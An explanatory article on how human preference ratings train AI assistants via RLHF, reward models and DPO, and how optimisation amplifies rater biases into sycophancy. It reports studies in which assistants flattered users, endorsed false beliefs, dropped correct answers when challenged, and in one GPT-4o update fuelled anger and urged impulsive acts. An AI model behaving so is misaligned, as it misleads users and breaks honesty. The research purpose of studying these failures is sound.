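# Biased, inconsistent and harmful human preferences, and what happens when AI models are optimised on them

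## How people's choices are turned into training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained partly on people's opinions of their answers. A developer shows someone two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and repeats this with many people and many requests. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer people chose. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write an exact formula for what people want from an answer. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert counts this as one of the main reasons the method works.

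Preference training is the general name for any method that moves a model towards preferred answers. It comes late in a model's development. The developer first builds a pretrained model by training it only to predict text. The developer then trains this model on example requests and good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. This second step is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the starting model for preference training.

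### One comparison, from rater to reward

Suppose a user asks a language model to polish the opening line of a speech, which falsely claims that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. A language model generates each answer partly by random choice, so the developer can run the starting model twice on this prompt and get two different answers. Answer A praises the line and polishes it. Answer B points out the mistake and suggests another opening. A rater, meaning anyone whose judgment of answers is used in training, reads both and picks A.

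The developer now has one item of preference data, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. It doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing A. The rater may have liked A's tone, not known the facts about the Wall, or thought that B ignored the request. The choice also doesn't guarantee that A is right. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

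To generalise from such records, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers, it sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the formula gives the matching probability of 0.6 when A's reward exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, which is about 0.41. An even split implies a difference of zero, and a 90 to 10 split implies a difference of about 2.2.

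Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, they compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, and they adjust the model to lower the average loss. If people split 60 to 40 between two responses, a predicted reward difference of 0.41 gives an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for no difference and 0.927 for an overconfident difference of 2. The best fit therefore reproduces the split, whatever caused it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

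This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero and no unit of quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, which represents whatever features of the answers the raters were responding to. If they chose an answer because it was friendly, friendliness raises the reward. Many different reward models can fit the same choices equally well yet give different rewards to kinds of answer that raters never compared.

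### From the reward to the trained model

The developer now lets the starting model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this would carry the model towards answers unlike any that raters had seen, where the reward means least. The usual objective therefore contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the quantity to maximise as

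E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The first term is the average reward of the answers that π gives. The second is the drift penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the answers the trained model now gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become since the start. β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes towards high reward.

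The speech example shows the trade. Imagine that the starting model gives only answers A and B, equally often, and that training could move it to giving A nine times in ten. The average reward would rise by 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.16, and the KL term would be about 0.37. At β = 1 the model pays the penalty in full and the move costs more than it gains. At β = 5 the penalty shrinks to about 0.07 and the move is worth making. The raters' split is the same 60 to 40 in both cases. The objective has an exact solution, an exponential reweighting of the starting model's answers by their reward, which reinforcement learning algorithms approximate in practice. (Notation varies. Lambert puts β in front of the penalty, so that a large β means weak pressure.)

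A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Here N, rather than β, controls how strongly the output is optimised for the reward model's score. A single answer has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth by that score, whereas the best of 16 has about an 81% chance.

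Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Under the objective above, an answer's reward can be calculated from the trained model as the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability, divided by β. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward and fits the language model directly to the raters' choices. If β = 1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often, a trained model that gives A one and a half times as often as B fits a 60 to 40 split exactly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF rests on an implicit assumption that can fail. The choice between the two methods matters little for the quality of the ratings, since both use the same comparisons as evidence and interpret them through Bradley–Terry.

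### Who the raters are and what they are asked

Professional annotators produce much of the preference data behind the most popular models. A laboratory hires them directly or, more often, contracts with a data company, and the two sides agree on written instructions that set out priorities and awkward cases. OpenAI published the instructions it gave to annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, a contract of about $500,000 is small and might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first deliveries serve partly to calibrate the annotators, and the laboratory expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. The comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so collection can go through many rounds, such as the 14 for Meta's Llama 2.

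Annotators are usually asked to compare answers. In an interface that Anthropic used in its early work on Claude, annotators talked with the model and at each turn rated their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. The even number of points ruled out ties. Before training the reward model, Anthropic reduced each rating to a binary choice, as others have done. The training data therefore didn't distinguish an annotator who found answer A marginally nicer from one who thought answer B unacceptable.

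Ordinary users also act as raters, but without guidelines. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers side by side and asked for a choice. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Developers can use such votes to train a model or only to compare models, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers from ChatGPT that were nearly the same in content, so a choice between them would provide little information. A simpler method is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer. Most users never say what they were judging, and things other than the content can sway them. For example, people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it replies too fast.

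These arrangements also differ in how much the rater has at stake. The person who wrote the speech wants to keep the line about the Great Wall, while a stranger comparing the two answers has no attachment to it. The researcher John Schulman has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since separating the two jobs might reduce flattery. With a thumbs button, the same person always does both. Lambert points out that separating the jobs is harder in a long conversation, because someone has to choose an answer before it can go on.

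### What the laboratories add to people's choices

No leading laboratory trains an assistant on raters' choices alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the company's training process, after it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users. The company runs supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or by existing models, then reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects the result. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but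 it published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

By 2026 researchers were describing three kinds of reward for this stage of training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and rewards from rubrics. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. With rubrics, an AI judge (a language model that rates answers in place of a person) scores the answer against a list of explicit criteria. Taste can matter even for a mathematics problem, because a developer may want to reward style or length as well as correctness.

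AI developers have not made public how much human choices still influence their newest models. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, OpenAI states that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. It also lists data from experienced professionals and synthetic data from its own earlier models. OpenAI does not specify there whether the interactions include thumbs ratings. In its safety overview of the same model, it attributes part of an improvement in alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but does not identify the graders. Anthropic says the later training of Claude Opus 4.7 aims to make the model behave in line with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants it to have. Human raters are still involved, though.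 The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the jobs Anthropic gives to crowd workers. Lambert concludes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer has openly released a model with all its human preference data and an account of how the data were collected.

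### Sycophancy, and three faults in ratings

Sycophancy, the fault that researchers have studied most closely, means agreeing with or flattering a user when the case calls for correction or doubt. Answer A is an example. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly in order to measure it. They use prompts that convey a false belief, either stated outright or built into a question, such as one asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. They measure a model's sycophancy as the average degree to which its answers endorse the belief, which for yes-or-no judgments is the share of answers that do. They don't count mistakes that the model would make without any hint of the user's opinion. Other researchers include excessive praise, uncritical moral approval or emotional validation even where nobody has made a factual error, so sycophancy rates from different studies are not directly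 comparable.

Sycophancy is a behaviour of the model, while the ratings behind it can be biased, inconsistent or harmful. Ratings are biased when they lean in one direction for reasons other than the quality of the answer. Lambert lists preferences for agreement, long answers and certain formatting, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Adding more raters with the same bias does not help, because it only makes the reward model's estimate of that bias more precise.

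Inconsistency means that the same person chooses differently on different occasions, or that different people choose differently. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. Some inconsistency only weakens the measured preference. If careful raters prefer B to A by 80 to 20 but half of all raters pick at random, the overall split falls to 65 to 35 and the implied reward difference falls from about 1.39 to 0.62, still in B's favour. Other kinds cannot fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, and B to a third answer, C, by the same margin. The formula then requires them to prefer A to C by about 69 to 31. With complex answers, people may instead prefer C to A, and giving each answer a single reward value cannot represent that cycle.

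With a harmful preference, the rater sincerely and steadily prefers something that is bad for the rater or for someone else, and a perfect reward model would record that preference accurately. OpenAI reported that the withdrawn version of GPT-4o not only flattered users but also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. An angry user may well want an answer that supports the anger, and may still want one the next day. Bias, inconsistency and harm can also occur together, and no one can tell from a single thumbs-up which of them, if any, lies behind it.

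Researchers disagree about which of these faults matters most and how far raters are to blame for what models do. A common view is that raters reward agreement, length and confidence over truth, and that optimisation amplifies what may begin as a slight bias. Some critics doubt that many of the ratings express a preference at all. Others accept the ratings as sincere but argue that a single reward cannot represent people who want different things. Some researchers, however, think raters are not the main cause of sycophancy. Researchers also disagree about whether training on approval makes answers better or only more convincing, whether what people approve of is good for them, and whether the remedy is to correct human ratings or rely on them less.

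## The view that raters reward agreement, length and confidence over truth

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra argued that training on human judgments could produce answers that please evaluators but are wrong. If raters cause this problem, preference data should show that they favor agreement, length and confidence. Researchers have since looked for these preferences in several public datasets.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) measured sycophancy in five assistants and then looked for its source in raters' choices. Later work takes their study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, as its starting point.

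### Sycophancy in five assistants

The assistants were Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 2. In one test, the researchers asked them to comment on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem, and sometimes added that the user liked it, disliked it or had written it. The comments on the same text changed to follow the user's opinion. One argument correctly explained why the Sun looks white from space. Claude 2 praised it as strong science when the user said they liked it, and faulted its premise when the user said they disliked it.

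The assistants also gave way when challenged. After each answer to a factual or mathematical question, the researchers replied that they didn't think it was right and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and changed its answer on 86%. GPT-4 gave way least of the five, at 42% and 32%. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Even when the user suggested a wrong answer tentatively, adding "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it under the wrong name, though each could identify the real poet when asked.

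All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so these results fit the view that raters are to blame. They don't establish it, because the assistants had much else in common and the researchers had no similar assistants trained without ratings for comparison. The ratings themselves provide more direct evidence.

### What raters rewarded in 15,000 comparisons

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They asked GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more authoritative. Each feature φ took the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were alike. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature in the formula

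P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward difference written out as a weighted sum. A positive weight means that, with the other features equal, raters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature. Using 23 features, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons held back from the fitting. That is nearly as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%.

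Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the features that raters in this dataset favoured most. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or hid one of the other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. But its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to roughly 56% (a difference of about 0.24 in the reward model's units). Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so these results don't show which raters prefer when truth and agreement conflict.

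The feature's fitted weight also mixes preferences with beliefs, because GPT-4 had to decide which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". An answer without meat ought to win when the user has stated a preference for a vegetarian recipe, but an answer that goes along with a user's belief that vaccines are dangerous ought to lose.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

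To separate agreement from truth, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using Claude 2's estimates of how likely each was to be true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was among the hardest. For each misconception they prepared a false answer that supported the user, a bare correction such as "That seems wrong to me", and a fuller correction that explained the mistake. To produce each false answer, they instructed a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

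The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the fuller correction above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also compared the false answers with the fuller corrections, five workers to each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

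The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement. The true answer only contradicted the user, without explaining why, while the false answer was the most polished of thousands. Adding an explanation to the true answer was enough to reverse the usual result. The 45% figure is stronger evidence, though it rests on only about 33 misconceptions. The researchers called the dataset a proof of concept and warned that some of its entries might be true. The hardest level includes the claim that modern diets are worse than older ones because of processed food, which a reasonable rater might well defend. The reward model had also learned partly from AI judgments about harmlessness, so its choices did not reflect human preferences alone.

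The human result has a different limit. The crowd workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes aren't evidence of how often users would reward an answer for confirming their own beliefs. The mistakes show only that a well-written falsehood can persuade someone who cannot look anything up.

### Confidence hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an experiment that varied how confident answers sounded and counted their errors separately. Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers scored the answers for quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Because an instruction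 might change the real number of errors as well as the tone, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The effect of tone was clearest in the cautious answers, where crowd workers marked more factual errors than in answers written without any special instruction. The researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were not neutral judges, since they knew what they were testing, but comparing their error counts with the crowd workers' showed an effect that a simple correlation between tone and ratings could not have shown.

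The link between misjudged errors and overall preference is less certain. Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53, but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that people may perceive a good answer as more assertive because it is good. In a separate part of the study, they used 900 answers to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreporting of the source text lowered it much less, so an answer can be wrong and still get a high overall score.

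### Length and formatting

Much of the evidence on length comes from the results of training. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported experiments on three datasets and concluded that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making answers longer. The study also questioned how well reward models learn from preferences. That matters for the case against raters, because a reward model may use length as an easy clue even if raters cared about something else that tends to accompany it.

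Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe the correlation between length and reward, and the resulting wordiness, as a recurring problem for both RLHF and DPO. They also found that length and sycophancy are linked in answers from eight language models. If longer answers also tend to be more agreeable, a preference for either trait will look like a preference for both in the data.

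Public voting gives a more direct view of what people choose. In 2024 the voting site Arena introduced a form of ranking that adjusts for style. An ordinary ranking gives every model a strength s and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference in strength. The adjusted version adds terms for the differences in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁ · length + γ₂ · formatting))

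Here "length" is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and "formatting" is how many more headings, lists and passages of bold type it contains. If voters tend to pick long answers, γ₁ captures that tendency, and a model no longer rises in the ranking just by writing more. Arena's operators found that length had by far the largest effect and that the formatting terms were minor. Some models fell in the adjusted ranking and others rose, so style had been affecting their positions. But the adjustment doesn't distinguish thorough explanation from padding, so a model that writes long answers because it explains things thoroughly loses some of the credit for doing so.

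### Comfort and tact in advice

People also ask assistants about quarrels, grief and work, where there may be no fact to check. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in such conversations using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by validating the user's feelings, by hedging instead of giving clear guidance, or by accepting the user's framing of the problem without question. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer did these things, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time on each measure.

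They then compared the chosen and rejected answers in four preference datasets. The answers to 1,445 requests for advice came from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and a random 10,000 pairs of answers on any subject came from HH-RLHF.

| Share of answers that | Advice, chosen | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| validate the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
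| avoid direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant, but those in framing were not, and the largest difference was only 6 points. By a rough calculation that assumes the two answers in a pair validate the user independently of each other, an answer that validates the user wins about 55% of the advice pairs in which the other answer doesn't. The equivalent figure for indirectness in HH-RLHF is about 56%. Both figures would be higher if the answers in a pair tend to resemble each other. They are close to the largest effect of a single feature in Sharma and colleagues' analysis. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets and also found a weak lean towards agreement, often largest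 where agreement was appropriate.

Finished assistants are much more lopsided than the ratings. On open-ended requests for advice, the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested validated the user in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for answers written by people. The 5-point lean in the ratings could explain much of that 50-point gap only if training enlarged the lean. In addition, the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

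The preference for indirect advice also complicates the claim that people reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive summaries and how-to guides scored higher, but raters in the datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined leaned towards answers that hedged or made suggestions. Both findings can hold, because a person may want firm instructions for making sloe gin and gentle ones for repairing a friendship, but together they rule out a general preference for forceful answers.

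### When a longer or warmer answer deserves to win

A feature can predict raters' choices without biasing them. Suppose raters care only about whether an answer contains a necessary step, and that 80% of long answers contain it but only 40% of short ones do. When a long answer is compared with a short one, only the long answer has the step 48% of the time, and only the short one has it 8% of the time. If raters choose at random in the remaining 44%, the long answer wins 70% of all comparisons. An analyst who recorded only length and choice would wrongly conclude that the raters strongly prefer long answers. The apparent preference would disappear if the analyst looked only at pairs where both answers contained the step or neither did.

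Lamparth and colleagues give a definition that captures the distinction. Let R be the true quality of an answer to a prompt x, and let φ₁ to φ_K be its features, such as length, politeness and hedging. The feature φᵢ is spurious if the expected quality

E[R | x, φ₁, …, φ_K]

stays the same whatever the value of φᵢ, with the prompt and all the other features held fixed. Raters show a bias when they reward a feature that is spurious in this sense. Preference data contain choices and no measurements of R, so they cannot by themselves reveal which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues add that many features are partly informative about quality, and so fall between the two categories.

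Length is clearly a mixed case. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, fuller corrections did better than bare ones because they gave reasons, which takes more words. The 23 features in their analysis included whether an answer was concise, informative or rigorous, but not its word count, so the analysis cannot show whether raters rewarded length itself. Complex language is also a mixed case. When Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the complex ones, so raters have some reason to trust such answers a little more.

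Warmth raises the same problem. Cheng and colleagues' measure counts a phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear this" as validation, whether or not the user's position has any merit. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, criticises the measure for this. In one experiment, a model wrote replies designed to score as low as possible on validation, indirectness and framing. The replies passed both Cheng and colleagues' test and the FIGS test of sycophancy, but most failed a further test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. A rater who rejects such a reply may be showing good judgment. Cheng and colleagues accept that the right amount of affirmation depends on the person and the situation, and their results on advice do not show how many of the chosen answers affirmed the user too much.

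*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes genuine agreement, where a model repeats a user's correct claim, from sycophantic agreement, where it repeats an incorrect one even though it could have given the correct answer. The paper found that language models have different internal representations of genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise, so researchers can strengthen one with little effect on the others. Evidence that raters reward agreement in general therefore doesn't establish that they reward sycophantic agreement, and it has even less bearing on whether they reward praise.

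The results that hold up best under this test come from studies where the researchers had some independent knowledge of the truth. Hosking and colleagues counted the errors themselves and found that raters missed more of them when an answer sounded confident. Sharma and colleagues used claims they had reason to think were false, and found that raters favoured corrections less often as the claims became more plausible. The evidence that people value length for its own sake is weaker, since none of these studies compared long and short answers known to be equally good.

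### Why a rater might choose the worse answer

The simplest reason is that checking facts takes effort. Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators look for shortcuts, so they rely more on qualities they can see at a glance, such as fluency, than on those they would have to investigate. Their crowd workers agreed closely on whether an answer had refused the request, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but scored only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. Carelessness doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers slipped in an answer to a different request, the crowd workers gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time.

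Crowd workers also marked those misplaced answers as more likely to contain factual errors and to contradict themselves, even though a summary of the wrong article can be accurate and consistent. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall opinion of an answer and let it influence their judgment of the details. In the same way, a rater who likes how easily an answer reads may be less inclined to doubt its facts.

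Sometimes more effort would not help, because the rater cannot check the answer or sees no need to. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's belief in a misconception as a rough guide to how many people would share it. One of their hardest items is the false claim that Georgia grows more peaches than any other American state, when California grows the most. A rater who believes this claim will think the correction is a mistake, and will consistently prefer the false answer while trying to reward the truth.

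Politeness may lead raters to prefer agreement, because telling people they are wrong risks making them lose face and ordinary manners discourage it. A rater who wrote the request may be hurt by a correction, while a rater judging someone else's conversation may find it rude. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what supports one's existing beliefs, can add to the effect when the rater is also the user. Cheng and colleagues point out that users may mistake an affirming answer for a neutral one, and that a single exchange gives little indication of whether a model affirms everybody.

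These motives call for different remedies. More time and a search engine would help the rater who is wrong about the peaches, but not one who knows that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon and still thinks it unkind to spoil the opening line of someone's speech.

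## Why optimisation enlarges a small bias in the ratings

Raters favour agreement only slightly, but assistants trained on their ratings can favour it far more. Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how training could produce this difference. They first work out how optimising for a fixed reward changes a model's behaviour, then trace that reward back to the raters' comparisons.

### How training reweights the starting model's answers

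The usual training objective has an exact solution, in which the optimised model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability, π₀(y | x), by e^(β × reward), then divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers.

Suppose a user states a false claim, and the starting model endorses it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one by 60 to 40, and nothing else about an answer affects its reward. As in the speech example, that split gives endorsing answers a reward advantage of 0.41. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^0.41, or 1.5. At β = 5, it multiplies them by 1.5^5, or about 7.6. This raises the odds from 30:70 to about 228:70, and the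 probability of endorsement from 30% to 76.5%.

| Optimisation pressure | Endorsement if raters prefer it 60 to 40 | Endorsement if raters prefer correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| β = 5 | 76.5% | 5.3% |
| β = 10 | 96.1% | 0.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 76.0% | 0.8% |

The raters' opinions are the same throughout each column. Developers want this effect because, as the right-hand column shows, a modest preference for correction is enough to make the model correct the user nearly every time.

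### The covariance rule

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour. Let g(x, y) measure how much of the behaviour an answer contains, for instance 1 if it endorses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β · r)) / Z

Training increases the behaviour exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that among the starting model's answers to the prompt, those with more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. In the example at β = 1, endorsing answers have a weight of 1.5 and correcting ones a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.105 and Z is 1.15, so endorsement rises by 0.105/1.15, or about 9.1 percentage points, from 30% to 39.1%.

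Training increases behaviour that correlates with reward, whatever the reason for the correlation, so it also increases features that merely accompany what raters value.

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the covariance has a simpler form. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that show it. The covariance is then p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in endorsement becomes approximately

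β · p(1 − p) · reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward of answers that endorse a user's false claim minus that of answers that correct it. Since β and p(1 − p) are both positive, the sign of the gap alone determines whether weak optimisation makes the model more or less sycophantic. In the example, this approximation predicts a rise of 0.085 at β = 1, close to the exact 0.091.

### How the raters' comparisons produce the gap

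Optimisation can enlarge a reward gap but cannot create one. The gap comes from comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. When raters compare two endorsing answers, their choice affects how those two rank against each other but does not favour endorsement in general.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the developer has unlimited data, the reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one. For each pair of answers, a 60 to 40 split in favour of endorsement gives log-odds of +0.41, and a 40 to 60 split gives −0.41. The average covers all possible pairs, each weighted by how often the starting model would produce it.

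A positive average means that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, whatever the user believes, and they can show this preference on prompts that take opposite sides of the same issue. A developer could therefore balance a dataset between two political camps and still train a reward model to favour agreement with both. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters prefer agreement either to be supportive or because they share the user's mistake, and they conjecture that the preference is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts.

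### Best-of-N responds only to rank

Best-of-N selection follows a different formula. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of a given answer. The change in the behaviour is then

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This result is exact for best-of-N and does not assume that training has reached its optimum. It depends on how answers rank by reward, not on how far apart their rewards are.

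In the example, every endorsing answer outranks every correcting one. Best-of-4 therefore selects an endorsing answer whenever at least one of the four draws is endorsing, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. This probability is the same whether raters prefer endorsement by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. The effect of training at β = 5 does depend on the size of the majority, and a 51 to 49 split would raise endorsement only from 30% to about 34%. In real use, rewards also vary with tone, detail and much else, so a very slim preference for endorsement would seldom determine which of four answers scores highest.

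### Where the simple rule fails

A model that almost always gives the same answer changes little, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. If the starting model endorses the false claim 1% of the time instead of 30%, and raters again prefer endorsement by 60 to 40, the rate rises to 1.5% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 5. This protection weakens as β increases, and the rate reaches 37% at β = 10. Only a starting model that never endorses the claim is protected at every β.

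Strong optimisation pressure can also reverse the direction that the reward gap predicts. As β grows, the exponential weighting increasingly favours the highest rewards, so a few high-reward answers can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all endorsing answers have a reward of 1, while most correcting answers have a reward of 0 and a few have a much higher one. Suppose that one correcting answer in ten has a reward of 2. The average reward is then 0.8 higher for endorsing answers than for correcting ones, and at β = 1 endorsement rises from 30% to 42%. At β = 5, however, the few high-reward corrections receive most of the weight, and endorsement falls to 3%.

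The reversal can also go the other way, when most endorsing answers are poor but a few are very persuasive, like the false answers that Sharma and colleagues selected for their high reward.

A majority of raters in favour of endorsement does not guarantee a positive gap either. Suppose that nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction by 60 to 40, but the tenth is so crude that it loses by 99 to 1. Raters then choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity. In this example, however, training at β = 1 still raises endorsement from 30% to about 37%, because it almost eliminates the crude answers and favours the other endorsing answers.

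The reward gap can also fail to reflect the raters' comparisons when their choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences, where the average log-odds are +0.32 but the fitted reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee a positive gap if no split is more lopsided than 90 to 10 and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. A consistent 60 to 40 preference is above this threshold, while 55 to 45, with log-odds of about 0.20, is just below it.

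### Testing the rule on reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether publicly available reward models have positive gaps. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which a user tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three reward models scored the answers. All three were trained on human comparisons, and they ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

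The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant than when the user suggested an answer. Since correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, optimisation would not necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall. If the gap in the worked example held on 35% of prompts, and an equal gap in favour of correction held on the other 65%, average endorsement would go from 30% to 28% at β = 1, 30% at β = 5 and 34% at β = 10. The average would barely change, but the model would go from being inconsistent on every prompt to being consistently sycophantic on about a third of them.

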